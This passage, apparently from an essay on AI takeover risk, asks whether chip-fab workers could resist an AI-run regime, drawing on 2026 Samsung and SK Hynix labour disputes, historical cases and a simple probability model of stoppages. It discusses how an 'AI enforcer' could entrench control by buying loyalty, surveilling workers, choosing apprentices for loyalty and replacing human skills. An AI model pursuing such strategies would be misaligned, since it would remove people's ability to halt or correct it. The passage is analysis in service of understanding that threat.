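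The regime could also buy loyalty. *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026) describes a deal worth roughly 700 million won per employee, or about $465,000 at May's exchange rate. Paying that to 5,000 essential workers would cost $2.3 billion a year, about a quarter of the annual cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. SK Hynix is paying 60% of the bonuses in its own shares, and Samsung's special bonus shares vest over two years, so both companies' workers gain if their employer does well.

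Large rewards also create new grievances. JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026) traces the Samsung dispute mainly to SK Hynix's bonuses, and Samsung's own deal then divided its workforce. Only 21.1% of voters supported it in a union whose members mostly work outside the chip business. Fan (2026), in *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*, reports that membership of the company's largest union, made up mostly of chip workers, fell sharply after the talks and that by June the union had apparently lost its majority status. In November, The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026) described plans for a further union, this one for consumer electronics staff.

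By 1 December Samsung had seven unions. 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 양대 노조, 0시 나란히 교섭 요구…2027년 임단협 시동*, reports that the largest had 53,595 members and had restricted new membership to the chip division in September. It and its closest rival have both asked to open talks for 2027, but they disagree about whether to bargain together. These splits weaken the workforce as a whole but may do little to weaken the chip workers, who have the most leverage and a large union that now accepts new members only from their division.

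Coercion can work even on highly skilled people. Stalin's secret police kept aircraft and rocket engineers in prison design bureaus, where Andrei Tupolev's team designed one of the Soviet Union's best wartime bombers. But frightened engineers have reason to hide mistakes, and a fab depends on people reporting small faults early.

Another method is to split up knowledge so that nobody understands the whole process. During the Second World War, thousands of young women at Oak Ridge operated machines that enriched uranium without knowing what the machines were for. But the physicist Richard Feynman later described finding uranium stored dangerously at the site because secrecy had kept staff from learning about the risks. In a fab, the same secrecy would also make it easier to lose a skill when the only person who had it died.

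Partial automation reduces the number of people who can stop the work. Samsung says it is introducing robots to operate production lines, manage facilities and move materials as part of a plan for AI-driven factories by 2030. In *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, the journalist Saleem interprets the plan as a way to escape the union's leverage. Workers could reach the same conclusion and strike while they still have leverage. The technicians who repair the robots would also gain leverage until robots could repair each other.

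### Would skilled workers want to resist?

Most of the chip workers' disputes have been about money. Tens of thousands of Samsung employees were ready to strike over their share of the profits, and the union's main demands did not concern how the chips were used. Iran's oil workers also wanted better pay, but higher pay did not satisfy them for long. Time's *One Man's Word Is Law* reports that they won pay rises of 22.5% and ordered the army out of the oilfields, while remaining loyal to Ayatollah Khomeini.

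Technology workers have sometimes objected to how their employers' products are used. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and the company decided not to renew the contract. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. Those employees could find work elsewhere, but a regime that ruled the whole world could prevent dismissed workers from doing so.

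Workers could also become less willing to resist over generations. An AI enforcer could select apprentices for loyalty and control what they learned about the time before it. Even workers who disliked the regime might hesitate to bring down a system that also ran their hospitals and food supply. Workers can also use leverage for any cause, as Ulster's strikers showed when they used it to destroy a government in which two communities had agreed to share power.

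### Is a smaller workforce stronger or weaker?

Suppose making chips takes N separate skills, k people have each one, and every person independently has a probability q of refusing to work. The fab stops if everyone who has any one skill refuses. The chance of that is:

P = 1 − (1 − q^k)^N

With 1,000 skills and a 10% chance that each person refuses, the fab is almost certain to stop if only one person has each skill. With three people per skill, the chance is 63%, and with five it is 1%. On this calculation, a small workforce has much more leverage than a large one, because a scattered minority can stop production without organising.

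In practice, people rarely refuse independently. A union, a shared grievance or a massacre can make all five people refuse together, and then the extra staff don't help the regime. A large workforce therefore has to organise to use its leverage, and a regime with good surveillance would try to prevent it from organising. The regime would be safest with several people for every skill and no way for them to coordinate. It could also train an AI to be one of the five, as long as robots or obedient novices could do the physical work.

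A small workforce doesn't need such organisation, but the regime can identify every member, pay them all lavishly and threaten their families. A thousand specialists who can each stop the fab can probably demand a very good life. Demanding a change in the founding rules would put that life at risk, so they might well become a privileged class with an interest in keeping the AI enforcer running.
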